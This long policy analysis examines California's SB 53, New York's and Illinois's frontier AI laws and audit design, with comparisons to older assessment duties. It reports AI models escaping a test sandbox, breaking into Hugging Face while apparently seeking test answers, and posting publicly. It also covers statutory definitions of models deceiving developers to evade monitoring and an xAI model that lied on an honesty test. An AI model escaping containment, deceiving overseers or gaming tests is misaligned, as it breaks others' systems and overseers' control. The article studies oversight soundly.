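California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't. The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. The EU's Code of Practice also asks developers of the most capable models to write and follow a safety framework, but signing the Code is voluntary.

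### Who the law covers, and for which risks

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later training counts towards the total, so a developer that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to train it further is over the threshold.

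Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could therefore train a model as capable as OpenAI's without having to publish a framework. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies, but it conceded in the Act's findings that their models may one day need a law too. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers, something they can't do under New York City's hiring law.

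"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that cost its victims $900 million and injured nobody would not meet the threshold.

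### What developers must write and report

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using models inside the company. Describing an approach is a light requirement. A developer could arguably cover the use of outside evaluators by explaining that it rarely uses them.

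The Act also requires a report with each new model and several reports to the state.

| Document | Who owes it | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days |
| Basic transparency report, such as a model's intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | The public | By the model's release |
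| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and outsiders' involvement | Large developers | The public | By the model's release |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
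| Report of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |

A system card, the long report that companies already issue with a new model, can serve as the transparency report. A developer may use a powerful model in its own research long before selling it, and the summaries of internal use cover this period, which the public can't see. Developers send the summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must publish anonymised totals of the incident reports every year from 2027.

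There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens during a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

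Only the fourth kind can occur without anyone suffering harm.

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

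The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but only from large developers. Like New York City's hiring law, SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. A court would have to decide whether a missing safeguard is one violation or a new one every day.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Outsiders can compare a developer's framework with its system card, but only someone inside the company can tell whether the system card is true. The Act therefore bars developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or a superior. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a reprisal such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous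 internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who maintains servers and notices that a safeguard is switched off may not qualify. An older state law protects employees in general when they report illegal conduct, so it could still protect the engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53. SB 53 also protects reports of serious dangers that break no law, but only when a covered employee makes them.

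### New York's version

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with later laws in New York and Illinois, which also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois adds yearly outside audits. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also has developers write their own frameworks, but it is stricter in a few respects. According to the governor's announcement, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines rise to $3 million after the first violation. The Act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers.

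### The company writes the rule

Suppose two developers each hire a team to attack the filter that stops their model from helping with biological weapons. The first developer's framework forbids a release if the team gets past the filter in under 40 hours. The second's allows a release once senior managers have considered the results and judged the safeguards adequate. Both teams succeed in 30 hours. The first developer breaks the law if it releases its model, while the second can lawfully release an equally dangerous model as long as its managers record their judgement.

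The first developer could also avoid a breach by changing its framework, which SB 53 allows. It could lower the limit to 25 hours on June 1, release the model the same day, and publish the new framework with a justification by July 1. The Act doesn't require the justification to be good. Journalists and competitors would notice the change, which might embarrass the company, but the attorney general would have no breach to prosecute.

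Real frameworks also leave room for judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal safety group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as it announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully increase overall risk. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework doesn't commit the company to any particular practice. The framework's tables do contain some firm instructions, however, and one of them led to the first public dispute under SB 53.

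### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rates it "High" for cybersecurity, a rating OpenAI had not given any earlier model. OpenAI's safety framework has two levels, High and Critical, and a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model could do this, but applied the rating as a precaution because it was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on three sets of tests. In one of them, it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for its predecessor.

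A High rating triggers safeguards. Some aim to stop criminals from misusing the model. Others guard against misalignment, where the model itself works against its developers, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not putting the misalignment safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

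The table sets out the relevant passages.

| Where | Wording |
|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework: safeguards for High cybersecurity capability | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment … for large-scale internal deployment" |
| Same row: description of the risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can bypass OpenAI's technical safeguards could compromise its ability to track and reduce all other risks |
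| Preparedness Framework: response to long-range autonomy | If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" |
| System card for GPT-5.3-Codex | The safeguards are needed "when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy" |

OpenAI's reading has some support. The second passage explains why the company would want the safeguard, and the danger it describes depends on autonomy. The third passage pairs autonomy with a High rating.

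The plain wording still favours the Midas Project. The first passage contains the instruction, and its only condition is large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could have added autonomy as a second condition there. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI might make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are adequate. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to argue in a safeguards report, with evidence, that the model lacked autonomy, and could not use that claim to skip the report. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for such a report.

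OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. In court, the attorney general would normally have to prove the breach, which could mean proving that the model had an ability OpenAI couldn't reliably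 measure.

The state might also have had difficulty proving that the Preparedness Framework was the document OpenAI was legally bound to follow in February. It could instead have accused OpenAI of making a misleading statement, since the company wrote in the system card's introduction that the High rating activates "the associated safeguards". But OpenAI explained later in the same document which safeguard it thought it didn't need, so it could plausibly claim to have acted in good faith.

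The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, but he did not announce a case (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

### Two frameworks at one company

On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations. OpenAI designates this document as its framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework still describes OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The two documents define the top level of cyber risk in almost the same words but attach different consequences to it.

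| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Top level for cyber risk | Critical | Tier 3 |
| What the model can do | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Nearly identical |
| What OpenAI must do | "Halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards | No express duty to halt; OpenAI may approve further development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable |
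| Role under SB 53 | Not the designated framework | The designated framework |

The newer document also doesn't contain the instruction at issue in February, so the same dispute could hardly arise under it.

Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic separated its legal framework from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's case, describes the legal framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy. The legal framework defines tiers of risk but ties no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also removed the voluntary policy's core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

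A company can reasonably limit its legal document to what the law requires, since a lawyer would advise the same in any industry. But the most specific promises, which are the ones an outsider could check, can then appear in a separate document that the duty to comply may not cover. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to both documents.

### The Hugging Face incident

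The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the test environment and were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

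OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. KQED reports that SB 53 didn't require it to, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The law's text is less clear. The fourth kind of critical incident requires no injury, and its exception applies to tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking skill.

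OpenAI would still have had a good case for not reporting. The escape would be reportable only if the models had used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI itself, and breaking through a company's defences isn't obviously the same as deceiving it. The escape would also have to demonstrate a materially increased risk of an incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A developer that must apply these tests within 15 days, when nobody outside the company knows about the incident, will probably decide that a doubtful case doesn't need to be reported.

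It was just as hard to settle whether the models had reached the Critical level. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …* that several experts thought they had. Calvin thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but saw some room for argument, because one part of the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", which the attack may not have shown. The other part requires novel attack strategies against hardened targets, but nobody has defined how novel the strategies or how hardened the targets must be.

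OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level and promised a technical report after a review. Nolan describes the pledge to halt development as voluntary, which seems right because two months earlier OpenAI had designated the other document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. Johnston also returned to the February dispute, because models that had reportedly operated on their own for days seemed to have the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had found lacking in GPT-5.3-Codex. These were newer models, so the incident doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong in February, but it does make the missing safeguards harder to defend in July.

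### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

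The proposed definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face without anyone having to prove a catastrophic risk. It would probably not cover another incident KQED describes, in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted something on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Posting there doesn't require breaking into anything. But a regulator would want to know about such an escape, because it reveals a containment failure before an outsider gets hurt.

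State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but that the work wasn't finished. By September he was calling the failure to cover the hack a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

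### Is a self-written rule worth enforcing?

The case for SB 53 is the "trust but verify" argument that Bommasani and colleagues made before the law passed. A group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace defends the same approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026). The group argues that early rules may be ineffective because AI changes so fast, but that waiting leaves people exposed. It considers the law a critical first step, and also wants California to build up independent evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives reports under the law.

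The February dispute supports part of this argument. The Midas Project could make a specific allegation because it could compare two public documents, and OpenAI had to explain itself publicly within days. However, OpenAI was already publishing frameworks and system cards before SB 53 required them. The law mainly added the threat of a penalty, and it is hard to tell how much that has changed what companies do.

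Gallagher thinks the threat is too weak and that the law encourages companies to promise less. Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year at the time of writing, so it took in $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation, about every 26 minutes. No independent body can settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before a model ships. Nothing prevents a company from weakening a commitment that has become inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

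A precise commitment can also distort testing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts this pressure when a firm must take costly action on whatever it finds.

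xAI's experience shows how a company can treat even a clear number. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, its framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, explaining that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49%. Under SB 53, the first release could have led to a fine, but xAI could have avoided one by writing the exception for coding models into its framework.

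Defenders of the law's flexibility, such as the policy analyst Dean Ball, reply that the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. Gallagher accepts this but doesn't think it follows that each company should write its own. American accounting offers another model, in which a specialist private board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Gallagher would want such standards even if outside audits became compulsory, because an auditor who checks a company against a vague framework will usually find that the company complied.

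### Liability under federal consumer law

A company's published safety claims can also expose it to enforcement under the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

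If a company told customers that it would withhold a dangerous model until certain safeguards were ready, and then released the model without them, the commission could argue that it had deceived those customers. That argument wouldn't depend on which document the company had designated under SB 53 or on whether the risk was catastrophic. The commission would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, which is easier for a statement in an advertisement than for a footnote in a technical framework. A company worried about such a case could test its claims more carefully or, more cheaply, publish fewer of them. SB 53 limits the second option, since a large developer still has to publish a framework, and a report with each new model.

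## Illinois: yearly outside audits of frontier developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor for yearly audits starting January 1, 2028. Neither California nor New York has such a rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks but doesn't require an outside check that they do. A California Assembly analysis describes a version of SB 53 with yearly audits of whether developers follow their own safety protocols, but the final law doesn't include them.

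Illinois otherwise copies most of California's design, including its computing and revenue thresholds and the ten subjects a framework must cover. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. From January 2027, large developers must also register with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of them. The list will show which companies accept that the law covers them, but it will omit any developer that privately decides it is below the computing threshold.

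### What the auditor examines and who sees the report

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which contains the duties copied from SB 53 on frameworks, model reports, summaries of internal risks and misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit doesn't cover them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as covering the whole Act, but the bill's wording is narrower.

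After the break-in at Hugging Face, an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI had followed its own procedure, because a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. The auditor would not have had to decide whether OpenAI should have reported the incident to the state.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The Act doesn't require auditors to hold a state licence or limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. Cen and Alur note that the EU's Digital Services Act sets a limit of ten consecutive years.

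In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The auditor must also describe their methods and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may redact it on much the same grounds as in California, such as trade secrets and public safety. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer withhold the same details from them. If an auditor found that a safeguard against biological weapons had failed, officials might learn only that the auditor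 had found a deviation and that the company had removed the details. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, receives unredacted model reports from companies that sign its Code of Practice.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be fined for skipping the audit or for not following its own framework. An audit report that finds a breach has no automatic consequence, but it would give the attorney general a signed account of the breach by someone who had seen the evidence. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who misses a breach.

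The first audit reports may arrive late. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on January 1, 2028, so on that day there will be almost no conduct to audit. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers run a trial audit first. A company could use the trial to fix real problems, or to rewrite its framework so that the audit is easier to pass.

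### Compliance, adequacy and safety

An audit could assess whether a company followed its framework, whether the framework is good enough, or whether the model is safe. The Act clearly covers only the first of these.

The two invented developers' biological weapons filters each failed after 30 hours. If both companies release their models, an auditor must report a deviation at the one with the 40-hour limit. At the company that leaves the decision to senior managers, the auditor finds a record of their decision and reports that the company complied.

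The Act barely addresses whether the framework is adequate. An auditor can object if one of the ten required subjects is missing. One of those subjects is how the company incorporates national and international standards, so an auditor might be able to say more once detailed standards exist. But the auditor's recommendations need only cover how the company can comply better, and a company can comply with a 25-hour limit as easily as with a 40-hour one.

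A model can meet a demanding framework and still be dangerous in a way that nobody thought to test. The Act covers safety only where the framework promises a particular test or result. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty (2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*) that a developer could do everything in its framework, have an evaluator confirm it, and still release something risky. He still called the law "a huge step forward" and wants the next step to be outside judgements on whether models are ready for release.

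An audit limited to compliance would still have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor could have asked for the evidence behind OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and would have had to put an interpretation of the disputed rule in writing. But this would probably have happened months after the model's release, since the Act doesn't require an audit beforehand.

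### What an auditor needs to see

If a developer reports that attackers needed 45 hours to get past its filter, how much an auditor can confirm depends on what the company lets the auditor see and do.

| What the auditor can use | What the auditor can learn | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework and model report | Whether 45 hours meets the company's own limit | Whether the test took place as described |
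| Unredacted reports, test logs and staff interviews | How skilled the attackers were and how the company counted the hours | Whether a better team would have been faster |
| Queries to the model with the filter on | How long the auditor's own team needs | How dangerous the model is without the filter |
| Queries with the filter off, and the training data | Whether the model has dangerous knowledge for the filter to block | Whether customers get the version the auditor tested |
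| The company's live systems and settings | Which filter customers are using today | Whether the company will change it next week |

Illinois gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. This should cover the test logs. The Act doesn't mention interviews or a right to query the model, and a developer might argue that "materials" means documents. It might also argue that an auditor who only has to confirm that a test took place doesn't need to repeat it. An auditor could reply that nobody can confirm a safeguard works by reading about it. The Act doesn't settle the disagreement, and the auditor would have to argue its side against the developer, its own client.

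Researchers disagree about how much access is enough. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need full access to how a company builds its system, but they treat black-box queries as the minimum. They argue that a bad answer to a query is conclusive, unlike much other evidence, because it certainly came from the system. Auditors can also run the same test on different models and repeat it after a company changes its training methods.

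Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to see much more, including the inside of the model, the training process, governance records and how the company divides its computing power. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they want auditors to assess the whole company. Queries can reveal that a model gives dangerous answers. They can't reveal that thieves could steal it, or that managers overruled the safety team. (Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work from such audits.)

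Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the first level, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess the company's risks as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet, so a determined company could still mislead its auditor and receive a clean report.

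The Illinois audit partly meets the second level because it covers internal controls and unredacted documents, but it falls short on timing. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to expire when the underlying facts change and developers to be reviewed again after major releases or serious incidents. An Illinois developer could replace its filter a week after the audit and leave the favourable report on its website until the next one.

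### The White House accord and California's AB 1

Six companies that signed a White House accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised to hire auditors sooner. They agreed in December 2026 to do so by the end of that month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

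All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The other deadlines are in an awkward order, because the companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards have to be in place. A company could consult its auditor while writing the standards, which might improve them, but the auditor would then be checking rules it had helped to write.

California's AB 1, introduced on December 7, 2026, would have the state assign evaluators to work inside large developers instead of letting companies choose their own, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally and before releasing it. They would also have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.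 The bill defines large developers as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, which would cover well-funded start-ups that SB 53's revenue threshold leaves out.

| | Illinois Act | White House accord | California's AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Voluntary commitments | Bill, not yet passed |
| Who picks the outsider | The developer | The company | The state |
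| Timing | Yearly audits from January 2028 | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | Evaluators embedded in the company |
| What officials could do | Seek fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Nothing under the deadlines themselves | Order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release |

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that AB 1 would let officials suspend a model. Of the bill's provisions, this one comes closest to addressing whether a model is safe, because officials could act on a danger even if the developer had fully followed its framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses the bill but expects its technical problems to need fixing, so its terms may change. The same article reports that the bill would lower the computing threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations.

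### Who can do the work, and for whom

Few people are qualified to do these audits. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. The wait until 2028 and the small number of companies the law is likely to cover both ease the shortage. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors with different skills form consortia. California has begun to organise the profession. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports on two new laws. One creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems. The other creates a state registry of AI auditors, which makes them easier to find but doesn't ensure that they are competent.

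TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would force private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. How subjective they are will depend largely on how precisely the developer writes its framework. An auditor can check a 40-hour limit against a log, but has to use judgement if the framework promises only "adequate" safeguards. A precise framework allows a more objective audit, but also makes the developer's breaches easier to catch.

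The auditor's dependence on the client is harder to fix. An auditor might earn $2 million a year from a developer and expect to keep the contract for four more years. If a critical report makes losing the contract 25 percentage points more likely, writing it costs the auditor $2 million in expected fees. This is legal in Illinois because the developer still pays in full for the current audit. The rules on financial interests and the lead auditor's signature counter this incentive, since an auditor caught approving a bad framework could lose other clients.

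One remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the auditor, as AB 1 proposes. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully under reforms that included assigning them to factories at random and paying them from a central fund. Brundage and colleagues favour standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and an official body to audit the auditors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. But the insurer's losses are capped at the policy's limit, so an insurer that would pay at most $500 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $50 billion.

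Developers also worry that audits could leak commercial secrets and dangerous information, such as an auditor's notes on how to defeat a biological weapons filter. Illinois lets developers keep the review on their premises and forbid auditors to copy documents or take notes. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under similar controls. But an auditor who leaves without notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding, and nobody can later check whether the audit was any good.

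### Whether federal law could replace the audits

Congress could end the Illinois audits before they produce much evidence. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes as bipartisan. According to Newsweek, it would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. No one has formally introduced it. If it became law in mid-2027, the override would last until mid-2030, long enough to block the Illinois audits of 2028 and 2029. Illinois could argue that some of the duties in its law concern the release of models and not their development, but the audit covers a framework that deals with both.

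The Illinois Act lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state has designated it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rule must require outside audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. Those audits must also cover incident reporting, which the Illinois audit leaves out. The White House accord is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary and so doesn't require audits.

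Federal pre-emption wouldn't have to meet that condition. Congress could override the state audits without replacing them, though the people who wrote the draft may not want that. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Trahan complaining about the lack of federal rules: "No independent auditors verify their safety claims."

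## What older assessment duties achieved outside AI

Almost nobody has measured whether AI assessment duties reduce harm, and some, such as the Illinois audits, have not started. Similar duties have existed for much longer in environmental law, military aviation and food safety, and there is good evidence of what five of these duties achieved or how they failed.

### Environmental impact statements

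The US National Environmental Policy Act, the model for most later assessment duties, requires very little of a federal agency after it has written its environmental impact statement, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989).

A company wanted to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service wrote a statement of almost 150 pages, with 12 appendices, that compared five levels of development. The state's largest migratory deer herd wintered in the valley. The statement included both the Forest Service's estimate that the herd might shrink by 15% and the state game department's estimate that the loss could exceed 50%. The Forest Service then chose the second-largest version, with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers.

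Local groups sued, and an appeals court sided with them. It held that the agency had to work out how to protect the deer and the valley's air before granting a permit, and to analyse the worst case if it couldn't get good data. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on both points. It held that the Act requires an agency to discuss possible safeguards in reasonable detail, but not to adopt them. Because the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", the Forest Service could have followed the procedure and then approved the resort without breaking the Act, even if it expected the whole herd to disappear.

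The ruling on worst cases is relevant to AI because developers' safety frameworks deal with disasters that have never happened. Federal environmental regulators once required a worst-case analysis when important facts were missing. After heavy criticism, they instead required a summary of the credible scientific evidence, partly because the old rule put too much emphasis on highly speculative harms. A developer writing about biological weapons would write a very different report under each rule.

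The court called the procedures "almost certain" to affect what agencies decide, but it cited no measurements. At Sandy Butte, the forester who approved the resort ordered some protective measures and made the permit conditional on an agreement with the state and the county. Nobody found out whether these measures would have worked, because the developer abandoned the resort in 1995. According to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history, the reasons were financial and logistical. The company had applied in 1978, so years of review and litigation may have added to those problems. If so, the Act protected the deer mainly by delaying the resort rather than through the contents of the statement.

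Researchers can say little more about the Act as a whole because it applied to every federal agency from 1970, leaving no comparable group of major projects that went ahead without a statement. Agencies may also drop their worst ideas before they write anything down. Laws on frontier AI will also be hard to evaluate for lack of a comparison group, since a handful of companies train the largest models and several laws cover most of them at once.

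Canada's directive and the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment also set no level of harm at which an agency must give up a system. An agency could carefully document that a benefits tool will refuse thousands of eligible people, switch it on, and still have met the duty to assess. A separate law would have to forbid that. The court's example of a separate prohibition was the Endangered Species Act, which bars agencies from jeopardising a threatened species however good their impact statement is.

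The deer assessment also had a safeguard that most AI assessments lack. A second public body had its own estimate of the herd, disagreed with the forecast, and had its disagreement recorded in the document before anyone made a decision.

### Factories that had to write plans

In the 1990s, fourteen American states required factories to plan how to prevent toxic pollution and to file public reports on their progress. The laws did not limit releases or prescribe equipment.

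Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested this with data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Large plants in every state already had to report certain chemical releases to a federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory, so the same measure existed for plants with and without a planning duty. Reported releases were falling across the country anyway, by more than 45% in the two decades after 1986, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of the state laws.

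Bennear therefore compared the changes in the fourteen states with the changes elsewhere. If the average plant cut its releases from 100,000 pounds to 74,000 where planning was compulsory, and from 100,000 to 80,000 where it wasn't, only the difference of 6,000 pounds would count as the effect of the law. Bennear also allowed for other regulations, the environmental preferences of each state's residents, and differences between plants and between the firms that owned them.

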